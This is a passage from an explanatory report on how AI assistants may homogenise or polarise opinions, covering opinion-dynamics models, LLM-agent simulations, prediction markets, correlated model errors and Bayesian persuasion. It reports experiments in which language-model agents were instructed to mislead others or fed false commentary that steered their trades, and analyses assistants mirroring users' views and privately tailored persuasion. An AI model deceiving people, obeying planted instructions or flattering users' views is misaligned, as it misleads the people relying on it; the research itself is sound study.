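Wu and colleagues model this by assuming that when the platform can't observe someone's opinion, it predicts the average of all the opinions it can observe. They prove that a change in one observed person's original opinion then affects even an unobserved person who never listens to friends, as long as the unobserved person gives the platform some weight. These guesses bring separate groups closer together. Suppose the towns ignore each other completely, b is 0.5, and the platform can observe only half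 of each town's residents. The gap between the towns then falls from 60 points to 41, whereas it would stay at 60 if the platform predicted everyone's opinion perfectly.

The team simulated the process on two real networks to test whether the results hold when the platform's predictions are imperfect. One consisted of 1,789 Yelp users who had reviewed the same oyster restaurant, with their star ratings as original opinions. The other came from Pokec, a social network whose profiles include attitudes to smoking. With b set to 1, the variance on the Yelp network fell almost to zero whether the platform predicted perfectly, used a plain average or applied either of two standard statistical methods. The networks and starting opinions are real, but the updating rule and the value of b are assumptions, so the simulations show that the mathematical results are robust without measuring how strongly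 platforms influence people.

### Simulations with language models in place of people

Equations leave out what people say to each other, so some researchers simulate populations with language models that read and write arguments. Qiu and colleagues did this with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. They gave the agents starting beliefs about a question from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. In each round, another copy of the model combined the agents' statements into one and sent it to all of them. The agents' instructions described this copy as an expert and specified how much to trust it. The agents then revised their statements, and a larger model scored each one from 0 to 1.

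On all four questions, the agents converged on a position near 0.1 or 0.9. One question was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not stepping down. On this question, the agents began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that the agents converged on extremes across eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs.

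The loss of variety was expected, but the paper's theorem does not predict the extreme end points. If the expert had simply averaged the 100 statements, agents that started around 0.5 would have stayed around 0.5. Something in the language models must have pushed the group towards one end.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, identify a likely cause. They had groups of 30 agents, built on three families of open models, discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control, and tested which mechanisms best predicted how the agents' opinions changed. The most important was a pull towards a particular opinion, which depended on the language model and the topic, not on the agent's initial opinion. Including this pull reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. In several cases, the best predictions came from a rule in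 which agents ignored one another.

The agents had very little attachment to their original opinions, even though their prompts repeatedly restated their assigned stance. The fitted weights correspond to a λ of at most about 0.12, and below 0.04 for two of the three model families. Agents with so little attachment and a shared tendency towards one opinion will converge whether or not an expert advises them, so a simulation needs a comparison group without the expert to measure the expert's effect.

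Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that language models often do not average their own estimates with another agent's. The paper measured how eight small open models changed their stated probability for a claim after receiving another agent's figure. In 22% to 68% of exchanges, depending on the model, the new figure lay outside the range of the two old ones. When the two agents disagreed by at least 30 points, between 5% and 24% of updates moved away from the other agent's figure, which no averaging network with positive weights can produce.

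Dhayalkar then fitted a rule to these exchanges and used it to simulate populations of 10,000. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average belief. Populations based on four of the eight models came to believe well-known falsehoods, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory, whatever the shape of the network. In groups of 12 live agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 points, while changing the language model moved it by up to 82.

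In these simulations, stubborn agents prevented agreement but moved the average opinion less than simple averaging would predict. Dhayalkar fixed the opinions of up to 10% of the population at a probability of 95%, which moved the average by at most 15 points. If people gave equal weight to their own opinion and that of one random contact each round, a 10% minority would raise everyone else's average from 30% to about 81% within the simulation's 30 rounds. The share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 91% to 17% for one model and from 100% to zero for another.

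These results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the assistants most people use, and the large populations were simulated with the fitted rule rather than with live models. Researchers also disagree about how badly the classical models fit. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to the early rounds of discussions between AI agents and used it to predict the later ones. For most AI model families, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation. The findings are partly compatible, because a rule with weights fitted to one discussion can predict the rest of that discussion well and still fail to predict where a new group will end up.

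In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) stored each agent's belief as a number and updated it with a fixed rule rather than a language model. The language models only put the number into words and estimated other agents' beliefs from what those agents wrote. The familiar patterns then returned, with agents with little attachment reaching consensus and groups that included strongly attached agents settling close to the levels the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts.

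The opinion on which the easily persuaded agents agreed depended on the language model. All the populations started with an average of 50% on an invented policy question. Those that used GPT-5.4 agreed on 50%, those that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15% and those that used Llama 4 Scout on 1%. Akbar and colleagues trace the difference to small, consistent errors in expressing and reading opinions, which accumulate over many exchanges. An error that moves the average by one percentage point per round would take a group from 50% to 90% in 40 rounds. Such errors may also partly explain why the agents in the simulation by Qiu and colleagues ended up at the extremes.

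Simulations with language models are therefore weak evidence about human beliefs. The agents' final opinions mostly reflect the language model, and the agents may converge only because they are copies of one system and easily drop their initial opinions. Akbar and colleagues state that their simulations are not predictions of how people change their minds, and Probine and colleagues warn against using such agents in place of people without independent validation. To validate the agents for studying homogenisation, researchers would have to show that the agents keep as much of their original opinions as people do after talking to an assistant.

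## Influential traders, and the checks on them that an assistant's users lack

Investors discuss the assets they trade, but they can also bet against one another's opinions. Pedersen (2022), in *Game On*, models both by adding DeGroot averaging to a market for a single asset. The model shows how far an influential person can move a price when other people can profit from that person's mistakes.

At the start, each investor has one piece of information about the asset's value, and the pieces together reveal it exactly. Naive investors then repeatedly average the opinions of the people they follow, always with the same weights. Fanatics listen only to themselves. Rational investors listen to everybody once, work out the value and never change their minds, because later rounds contain no new information.

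From then on, fanatics and rational investors are both stubborn nodes, so only their opinions affect the long-run outcome, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The naive investors' starting opinions fade with each round of averaging. Each naive investor ends up with a mixture of the stubborn nodes' opinions, and the mixtures differ because they follow different sources.

In Pedersen's example, five investors have equal wealth: an influencer, two followers, a fanatic and a rational investor. The naive ones use these weights:

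| | Own opinion | Influencer | Fanatic | Rational investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Influencer** | 0.7 | – | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Each follower** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The rational investor correctly values a share at 400, and the fanatic values it at 500. The influencer gives twice as much weight to the fanatic as to the rational investor, so the influencer's opinion settles two-thirds of the way from 400 to 500, at about 467. The followers settle at about 461. If we leave aside the part of the asset's value that everybody knows, the price settles at the wealth-weighted average of all five opinions, 457.8.

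The fanatic therefore has 57.8% of the long-run influence on the price, a share Pedersen calls thought leadership. The calculation starts with the fanatic's share of total wealth. For each naive investor, it then adds the attention that investor gives the fanatic, multiplied by the investor's "influencer value", which measures how much the average opinion depends on whom that investor listens to. This value is 1.56 for the influencer and 0.33 for each of the two followers, so the fanatic's share is 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.56 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.578. If the influencer moved 10 points of weight from the rational investor to the fanatic, the price would rise by 15.6, compared with 3.3 if one follower did the same. Pedersen's real-world example is GameStop, a retailer whose share price rose in 2021 when Elon Musk tweeted a link to the forum where its most enthusiastic buyers met.

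Even if the fanatic had no money and the other four had equal wealth, the same formula would give the fanatic 47% of the influence, and the price would settle at about 447. This variation isn't in Pedersen's paper, but it is the closest case to an AI assistant, which can influence a price through the people it advises without owning anything.

### Why rational traders do not remove the error

The price of 457.8 already reflects rational investors' bets. They know the price is too high, but they dislike risk and have limited wealth, so they bring it only part of the way down. The rest of the error lasts until the true value becomes public.

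Some rational investors even add to the error at first. Suppose the true value has a 10% chance of becoming public in each period. If the price is 20 above that value and will otherwise rise by another 5, a short-term trader who holds the asset expects to gain 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 per share. Later, when the price is 50 above the true value and will otherwise rise by only 1, the trader would expect to lose 4.1 per share by holding it, and so bets on a fall. Pedersen proves that short-term traders follow this pattern in a symmetric version of the model and cites evidence that hedge funds did much the same during the internet bubble.

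Bets against a fanatic affect the price but don't change the beliefs of naive investors, including the fanatic's followers, because investors in the model learn from conversation and not from the price.

Some evidence suggests that conversation affects real investors in this way. Hatcher and Hellmann (2023), in *Communication, networks and asset price dynamics*, cite a study by Jiao and co-authors in which coverage in traditional news media predicted less trading and lower volatility afterwards, while social media coverage predicted more trading and higher volatility. This would make sense if some investors mistake repeated news for new information, which is the double counting that DeGroot averaging implies.

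### How betting changes the weights

In Pedersen's model, investors' wealth stays the same whether their bets succeed or fail. In a real market, investors who lose money have less to bet next time, so their influence on the price falls.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out this effect for traders who follow the Kelly rule, which sets each bet at the share of wealth that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If a "yes" share costs m, a trader who believes the probability is p bets (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on "yes" when p is above m. When p is below m, the trader bets (m − p)/m on "no". A trader with wealth w therefore buys w(p − m)/[m(1 − m)] "yes" shares, where a negative number means "no" shares. Since every "yes" share needs a matching "no" share, the quantities w(p − m) must add up to zero across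 all traders. If w is each trader's share of total wealth, this gives

m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The price is therefore the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose one trader has 60% of the money and thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, while everyone else thinks it has a 50% chance. The price is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%.

If the event doesn't happen, the whale's share of the money falls from 60% to 37.5%. Each trader's share is multiplied by the probability they gave to the actual outcome and divided by the probability implied by the price. The whale gave a 20% chance to the event not happening and the price implied 32%, so its share becomes 60% × 20/32. This is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of probability. If the traders then bet on a similar event with the same beliefs, the price is about 61%.

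The table shows the result of ten such events in a row. The order in which they happen or fail to happen makes no difference.

| Events that happen, out of ten | Whale's final share of the money | Price for the next event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 54% |
| 6 | 39% | 62% |
| 7 | 72% | 72% |
| 8 | 91% | 77% |

The market reduces a whale's influence only when the whale is wrong. If only half the events happen, the whale loses most of its influence, but if eight happen, it was right and ends up with nearly all the money.

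Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that, for any sequence of events, the market's probability for the whole sequence is at least any single trader's probability for it multiplied by that trader's starting share of the money. So if the best forecaster starts with 1% of the money, the market's probability for the whole sequence is at least a hundredth of that forecaster's, even after a thousand events.

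The traders in this model keep their opinions and only their weights change, so the market's forecast can become more accurate while they go on disagreeing. In the DeGroot model, by contrast, people revise their opinions using fixed weights.

Traders who defer to the price weaken the correction. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who stakes half the Kelly amount bets like one who stakes the full Kelly amount on a belief midway between their own and the price. Such a trader also affects the price as if they had half their wealth. If everyone except the whale staked half the Kelly amount in the first example, the price would rise from 68% to 72.5%.

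These exact results also depend on traders' attitudes to risk. In *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) prove that the price approaches the geometric mean of traders' beliefs if the traders have exponential utility. Such traders stake the same amounts whether they are rich or poor, so losses would not reduce a whale's influence until the whale ran out of money.

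### Attempts to move the price

Smart and colleagues derive a formula for a market with one biased whale and many unbiased traders. As long as the whale keeps its share of the money, the error in the price equals that share multiplied by the error in the whale's valuation. In the example above, if the true probability is 50%, the whale's error is 30 points and the price is off by 0.6 × 30 = 18 points.

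Another simulation added a whale, a trader with a large share of the money, to a market with 100 well-informed traders. The whale's valuation was 10 points too high. It needed about 40% of all the money to distort the price noticeably, and its presence raised the other traders' median profit. Weak or moderate herding, in which the other traders based their estimates partly on the price, made little difference to how quickly the price recovered from a distortion. When they relied on the price entirely, the price recovered more slowly and swung back and forth.

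Laboratory markets have often resisted manipulation. In an experiment published in 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter used an asset that could pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one of the two amounts it would not pay and the other half knew the other, so together they had enough information to work out what it would pay. The researchers paid some traders extra for pushing the price up, but this did not make prices less accurate, because the other traders adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade. In *Information Aggregation in Experimental Asset Markets in the Presence of a Manipulator* (2010), the manipulator was a robot that bought shares at the start of each trading period and sold them later. It raised the average price only when the asset had its lowest possible value.

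Manipulators may even make prices more accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model traders who don't know exactly what price a manipulator wants. These traders allow for the manipulator's average expected push on the price, so only the unpredictable part of that push causes mispricing. Well-informed traders can profit from the mispricing, which gives more traders a reason to become well informed.

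Evidence from a working market is less reassuring. Rasooly and Rozzi ran their field experiment on Manifold, a prediction-market site whose users could at the time give their winnings to charity. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups, then raised prices by 5 percentage points in the first, lowered them by 5 in the second and left the third alone. The resulting 10-point gap between the first two groups was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

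Part of the explanation is that these markets were small, with an average of 27 traders each. The researchers also excluded any market in which moving the price would have cost more than about $2. After a week, the price had returned 33% of the way in markets with more traders than the median, compared with 17% in the others. The small size of the push probably mattered too, because a price 5 points off still looks plausible. But low stakes can't be the whole explanation, because a push of 4 points also faded only partly within a week in a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars.

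Rasooly and Rozzi also simulated such a market to see why traders might leave the error in place. With 11 traders who never learned from the price, it returned only about 40% of the way because the traders had limited money and disliked risk. When traders adopted the price as their own belief, it did not return at all.

Distortions can disappear much faster in other settings. Rasooly and Rozzi recount that the economist Colin Camerer placed large random bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds was gone within around 20 minutes. Races are frequent and soon over, and racegoers may largely agree on what the odds should be. Other traders can therefore correct a price, but their ability to do so varies greatly. It appears weakest where few people trade and the outcome won't be known for a long time.

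### Counterparties, budgets and settlement

These studies are all about traders, and none compares a whale with a chatbot that advises the public. The comparisons below are therefore inferences from the trading models and from how assistants work.

When a whale gets the price wrong, other traders can profit by betting against it. If the whale pushes the price from 68% to 75%, someone who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain 25 cents on each "no" share instead of 18. A user who spends an evening checking a doubtful answer from an assistant has no such reward. They gain only a better answer to their own question, however many other people received the same mistake.

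But counterparties protect the price more than they protect beliefs, as Pedersen's naive investors show. Someone persuaded by a whale's public statements may stay persuaded while other traders bring the price down. If people could bet against an assistant's answers, the bets would not stop its users from adopting the same beliefs, but they would give some people a reason to keep looking for evidence against those beliefs, and a public price would show everyone else that informed people disagreed.

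A whale's influence is also limited by its budget. In the earlier example of two towns whose residents keep part of their own view, the assistant moved each town's average opinion about 19% of the way towards its answer. By Smart and colleagues' formula, a whale needs 19% of the money in a market to move the price by the same proportion, and ten times as much money to do this in ten markets of equal size. An assistant doesn't use up its influence on one question by answering another. Its influence depends on how many people use it and how much they trust it, and both can stay high on subjects where its answers are poor.

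Markets also eventually pay out bets according to what happened. In Pedersen's model, the amount long-term investors bet is proportional to the chance that the true value becomes public in any given period. Many questions that people ask assistants, such as whether a tax is fair or a historical figure deserves admiration, will never have an agreed answer, so no market could settle bets on them.

When a question does get settled, careful users could in principle adjust their trust in an assistant, much as a market shifts money away from traders who were wrong. Suppose someone gives 60% weight to an assistant that puts the chance of an event at 80% and 40% to their own estimate of 50%. If the event does not happen, then under Bayes' rule they should cut the assistant's weight to 37.5%, just as the whale's share of the money fell. To do this, they would have to remember the assistant's estimate,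 check the outcome and repeat the exercise many times. Each user would also learn only from the few answers they checked, whereas a lost bet reduces a whale's influence on the price that everybody sees.

However, a public price can also spread a large trader's error when other traders follow the price. An assistant's users have no shared number like this to follow, but they also have no way to notice when many people's beliefs have shifted in the same direction.

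An experiment with AI agents suggests that a market's checks are most useful when most participants are dishonest. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small language model answer questions with two possible answers, either by trading or by debating. When they instructed one copy to mislead the others, debate gave the right answer 74% of the time and the market 68%. When they instructed nine to mislead, debate fell to 44% and the market to 60%. Neither method worked well in that case, since guessing would be right half the time.

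### What could take the place of these checks

A dissatisfied user's simplest option is to leave, but one departure reduces the assistant's overall influence very little. In the two-town example, the assistant narrowed the gap between the towns from 60 points to 48.6. If one resident in ten stopped using it, the gap would still narrow to 49.6. Those who left would still hear its answers from their neighbours. Leaving works as a check only if many people do it, and the people the assistant has misled most have the least reason to leave.

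Outside evidence probably helps more. Rasooly and Rozzi found that when Metaculus, another forecasting site, carried the same question, the price returned 47% of the way in a week, compared with 23% for other questions. The difference was only marginally significant, but it fits their model, in which traders with their own estimate are less likely to take a distorted price as information. An official statistic or a newspaper could help an assistant's users in the same way, provided they look at it and it doesn't itself depend on the assistant.

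Experts can also criticise an assistant's answers publicly. If they convince the company, it can correct the answer for all users at once, faster than traders can change people's beliefs. But an expert's reward, unlike a trader's, doesn't automatically grow with the size of the error, so minor errors that affect millions of people may go unexamined.

Criticism can also make people too suspicious. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran an experiment in which managers could use market prices to make decisions. When manipulators were present, the managers underused the information in the prices. Suspecting manipulation led to worse decisions even when there was none. If users respond to criticism of an assistant in the same way, some will stop trusting correct answers.

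Rival assistants are the most obvious substitute for counterparties, because a user can ask two of them the same question. Their value depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose N forecasters each have an error variance of σ² and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The average of n independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

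n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Begin and colleagues measured these correlations for four families of small open models. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for two runs of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families. At a correlation of 0.68, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. At 0.40, ten are equivalent to about 2.2, and adding more could never raise that above 2.5 (1/0.40). Competing models therefore add some independence, but much less than one would expect from the number of products on the market.

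More capable models may be even more alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. This part was more strongly correlated between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. They estimated that a very large mixture of such models would provide only about as much diversity as two independent ones.

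### Traders who use the same models

Markets lose some of their protection when traders consult the same AI, which is becoming easier to do. In May 2026, the US trading platform Robinhood announced that customers could connect AI agents to their accounts (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*).

If every trader takes the same wrong probability from the same assistant, the wealth-weighted price equals that probability and nobody expects to profit by betting against it. The market still has money, a public price and settlement, but nobody to take the other side of a bet. Settlement doesn't help much because it moves money from worse forecasters to better ones, and these traders are all equally wrong.

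The markets that Begin and colleagues set up came close to this. Ten copies of one model, all trying to answer correctly, made errors with a correlation of 0.70, so the group was equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10/(1 + 9 × 0.70)). Their market was right 68% of the time, no better than one copy alone, which was right 70% of the time. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 copies did about equally well.

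The main cause was preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for a version with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. It also raised the larger version's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so it improved the individual model while making its copies less useful to one another. The researchers note that the correlations may be higher than they would be on other subjects, because the questions came from a test built around common misconceptions.

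Ross and colleagues found that language-model traders can also improve a market. They simulated an asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. With only language models trading, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. But random traders are easy to beat, and the models received an estimate of the true value, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would improve on informed people.

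The two findings are compatible, because the effective number of forecasters measures independence, not accuracy. Suppose a thousand people typically err by 20 points, and any two of their errors have a correlation of 0.2. They are equivalent to about five independent forecasters, and their average typically errs by about 9 points. If they all adopt the answers of models that typically err by 8 points with a correlation of 0.7, they are equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters, but their average typically errs by less than 7 points. A group can therefore lose most of its independence and still become more accurate, if the shared source is accurate enough.

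In a further test, Ross and colleagues gave every language-model trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower estimate. When only language models were trading, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline. When the true value jumped, many of the models sold instead of buying. They may partly have been following the commentary's instruction, but the market also had no other kind of trader to take the opposite view.

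Traders also need to learn from one another, and language models do this only up to a point. In Galanis's experiment, three AI traders each received private information about a question, and together they had enough to answer it. The median market probability of the right answer was nearly 1 in the two easier versions. It fell to 0.73 in a harder version and to 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest, where traders had to reason at length about what the others knew. Newer models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. People reach a similar limit in comparable experiments. These results depend on each trader knowing something the others don't, which is less likely when they all ask the same assistant.

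Outages can show how much a shared source affects real traders, because they remove it at times the traders didn't choose. Pedersen cites a study by Eaton and co-authors, which found that when outages at Robinhood stopped its customers from trading, the prices of the shares they favoured became less volatile. An outage at a popular AI assistant would allow a similar comparison. If traders' bets became more varied during the outage, that would be evidence that the assistant normally makes their decisions more alike. A drop in trading volume alone would not show this, since people may trade less just because they have lost a convenient tool.

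## What follows when each user's conversation is private

In the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, an answer has the same effect on a reader whether they see it privately or along with a whole town. The equations include each source's opinion and weight, but not who else heard it.

People in these models also never ask where a neighbour's opinion came from. Both omissions matter when many people privately consult a single source. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting errors, describes this as a new form of social influence.

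### Friends who asked the same assistant

Suppose Fay wants to know whether a local factory will close this year, and at first she thinks the chances are even. She asks an assistant that is right about such questions 80% of the time, and it answers that the factory will close. By Bayes' rule, her odds of closure are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Then her friend Gil tells her he also expects it to close.

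If Gil relied on an independent source that is also right 80% of the time, Fay should multiply the odds by four again, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. If he asked the same assistant and it gives everyone the same answer, his agreement adds nothing and she should stay at 80%. If four friends had all asked that assistant and she treated their opinions as independent, she would reach 99.9%, although the answer they share would still have a one in five chance of being wrong.

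Usually Fay won't know whether Gil asked the same assistant. If she thinks there is an even chance that he did, his agreement should raise her estimate only to 86%. If he had said that the factory would stay open, she could have inferred that he had used another source, and her estimate should have returned to 50%. As more people rely on one assistant, agreement between friends should therefore count for less, but disagreement should count as much as before.

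Two people who read the same newspaper article will often recognise it when they talk. Private conversations with an assistant make a shared source harder to notice, and people often double-count a shared source's information even when they know about it. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, call this error correlation neglect. DeGroot averaging assumes the same double counting.

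In their main experiment, four computers each produced an independent estimate of an unknown quantity. Participants saw computer A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries. For one group, the intermediaries passed on the estimates of the other three computers. For the second group, each intermediary averaged one of those estimates with computer A's and reported the result, so computer A influenced all four numbers.

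An earlier version of the paper, by Enke and Zimmermann (2013), gives an example. The four original estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The first group's median answer was 7.95. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the intermediaries worked, so they could recover the original numbers with simple arithmetic, but their median answer was 9.2. Simply averaging the four reports would have given 9.88.

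In the later version, Enke and Zimmermann scored participants from 0 (fully corrected for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it). The median score was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with independent ones. Tripling the payment for accuracy made almost no difference. When the researchers sorted participants into three types, 69% belonged to a type that corrected for very little of the overlap and 14% to one that corrected for nearly all of it.

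The median score fell to zero in a simpler version of the task, and the published article reports that drawing people's attention to the overlap had large effects on their beliefs. Two friends discussing one assistant's answer are closer to the simpler version, so they may well correct for the overlap if they know they both asked it. But participants in the experiment had a diagram showing where each report came from. Fay has no such diagram, and she can't learn whether Gil asked the same assistant from a reminder to watch for shared sources.

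Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, show that when people's errors are correlated, the most accurate average may give some people negative weight, which ordinary averaging models don't allow. Suppose an assistant's error has a variance of 1, and a friend's error is 1.5 times the assistant's plus some independent error, for a total variance of 4. The best combination gives the assistant a weight of 125% and the friend −25%, because the friend's opinion is useful mainly as a sign of which way the assistant is wrong.

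Users who want a second opinion may ask another assistant instead of a friend. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how likely a unanimous answer is to be right when advisers err independently. By their formula, when three advisers who are each right 70% of the time agree, they are right 93% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is still 70%, but the user sees three matching answers either way. Real assistants fall between these cases because their errors are partly correlated, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found.

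### A different message for each person

Private channels also allow a source to give each person a different message. Economists study what a sender could gain from doing so in models of Bayesian persuasion. The sender knows something the receivers don't, and commits to a rule for what to tell them. The receivers know this rule and use Bayes' theorem to interpret what they hear, so the sender can't fool them on average. Persuasion is called private when each receiver gets their own message and public when everyone gets the same one.

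*Algorithmic Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko and Barman, 2017) gives the example of a lobbyist who needs a certain number of politicians to support a proposal. Suppose the lobbyist needs 50 of 100 votes. The proposal has a 25% chance of being good, only the lobbyist knows whether it is, and each politician votes for it if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good.

With public messages, the lobbyist's best rule is to recommend every good proposal and a third of the bad ones. Half of the recommended proposals are then good, which is just enough to persuade everyone, and a proposal passes 50% of the time.

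With private messages, the lobbyist again recommends a good proposal to everyone. If the proposal is bad, two times out of three the lobbyist recommends it to 50 randomly chosen politicians and advises the others against it. When a politician hears a recommendation, there is still a 50% chance that the proposal is good, so they vote for it. The proposal now passes 75% of the time.

The average number of votes is 50 under both rules. Private messages help the lobbyist because a bad proposal gets exactly the 50 votes it needs, instead of either 100 or none. They don't make any individual politician easier to persuade.

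*Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) shows how much more effective private messages can be than a public one when a sender needs to persuade only one person. In an example with 99 receivers and a 1% chance of the favourable state, private messages always persuade at least one receiver, while a public message succeeds at most 2% of the time.

Privacy doesn't always help the sender. A company that earns the same amount from every customer it persuades gains nothing from private messages if the customers are identical, because only the average number persuaded matters. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, prove that when each additional follower is worth more to the sender than the last, the sender does best by making its recommendations to different receivers coincide as much as possible. If the receivers are identical, a public announcement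 works equally well.

Privacy again makes persuasion easier when people differ in how much evidence they need. For example, the starting chance might still be 25%, with one person acting once they think the chance is 50% and another only at 75%. Private messages can then persuade an average of 0.83 of the two people, compared with 0.67 for the best public message.

In the lobbying example, a public message leaves all the politicians with the same belief. When the lobbyist promotes a bad proposal privately, half of them think it has a 50% chance of being good and half know it is bad. The lobbyist wins by making their beliefs differ, the opposite of homogenisation.

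However, there is a limit to how far apart private messages can push the beliefs of well-calibrated people. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) shows that if two people both start at 50%, the expected gap between their beliefs can't exceed 50 points. A sender can reach this limit without lying, by telling one person the truth and the other nothing. *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (2022) extends the result to any population of even size, where telling the truth to exactly half the people produces the widest split.

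Politicians can defeat the lobbyist's scheme by comparing messages. If two of them find they got different advice, they both know the proposal is bad, because the lobbyist recommends a good one to everyone. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies cases in which messages partly leak. It proves that fully private channels are always at least as good for the sender as any other arrangement, and that leaks restrict the sender only if one person sees everything another sees.

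A lot of leakage may therefore make no difference. By their result, a sender needs only 33 channels to persuade a billion people as effectively as if each had a private one, provided that each person sees a different set of 16. The proof uses a method from cryptography that splits a message into parts that reveal nothing until someone has all of them. Users who occasionally share a screenshot of an answer would therefore not limit a sufficiently sophisticated sender, although it is hard to imagine a real company using such an elaborate scheme.

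These theorems describe what a sender with a clear goal could do, and they aren't evidence that any AI company does it. They may understate the risk, because they assume that receivers know the sender's rule and account for what they are not told. In experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), many participants formed beliefs as if the information they didn't see did not exist. A user who sees only one side's arguments may make the same mistake.

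### When the answer follows the user's own view

An assistant can also tailor its answers without trying to persuade anyone, by giving users something close to what they already think. A simple formula shows how this affects the spread of opinions. Let a be the answer the assistant would give to someone whose view it knew nothing about. To user i, whose original opinion is s_i, it answers

a + c(s_i − a)

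If c is 0, everyone gets the same answer. If c is 1, users hear their own opinion back, and if c is above 1, they hear an exaggerated version of it. Suppose each user gives a weight of 0.3 to the answer and 0.7 to their original opinion. The user's final opinion x_i then satisfies

x_i − a = [1 − 0.3(1 − c)] × (s_i − a)

The bracketed factor is the same for everyone, so the assistant multiplies the spread of opinions by that factor too. The table applies the formula to two users who start at 20% and 80%, with a = 50%.

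| c | Answers the two users get | Their final opinions | Final gap | Spread multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 29% and 71% | 42 points | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 26% and 74% | 21.8% and 78.2% | 56.4 points | 0.94 |
| 1 | 20% and 80% | 20% and 80% | 60 points | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 14% and 86% | 18.2% and 81.8% | 63.6 points | 1.06 |

An assistant that mirrors its users' views therefore preserves most of the differences between them, and one that exaggerates those views widens the differences. Finding out how far assistants lean towards their users' views requires experiments.

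Mirroring also weakens the assistant's effect on the average opinion. If a were 70% and the users' average were 50%, the average would rise by 6 points when c is 0 but by only 1.2 points when c is 0.8. If c were 1.2, the average would fall by 1.2 points, away from the assistant's own answer.

The result is similar when people also influence one another. In the Friedkin-Johnsen example, an assistant with a weight of 0.07 narrowed the gap between two towns from 60 points to 48.6. If its answers instead followed each resident's original opinion, the gap would be 57.7 points with c at 0.8 and 62.3 points with c at 1.2.

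Imperfect mirroring may only delay homogenisation if people forget their earlier opinions and ask again. With c at 0.8, the gap between the two users shrinks by 6% each round. After ten rounds it is about 32 points, compared with less than 2 points when c is 0.

The formula also assumes that people average their own opinion with the assistant's answer, which makes perfect mirroring harmless. Mirroring does harm if users treat the answer as new evidence. Suppose one user puts the chance of an event at 70% and another at 30%, and each hears their own side confirmed by an assistant they believe to be right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule they move to about 90% and 10%, so the gap doubles from 40 points to about 80. This is another case of double counting, because each user counts their own opinion twice.

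*Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that giving people the same answer can move their beliefs further apart if the answer links two questions without settling either. Suppose one person thinks there is a 70% chance that a new medicine is safe and a 60% chance that the agency that approved it is competent. Another person's figures are 30% and 40%. An assistant convinces both people that the two claims are either both true or both false. The first person should then give each claim a probability of 78%, and the second 22%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 56 on the medicine and from 20 to 56 on the agency, which cannot happen in an averaging model with positive weights.

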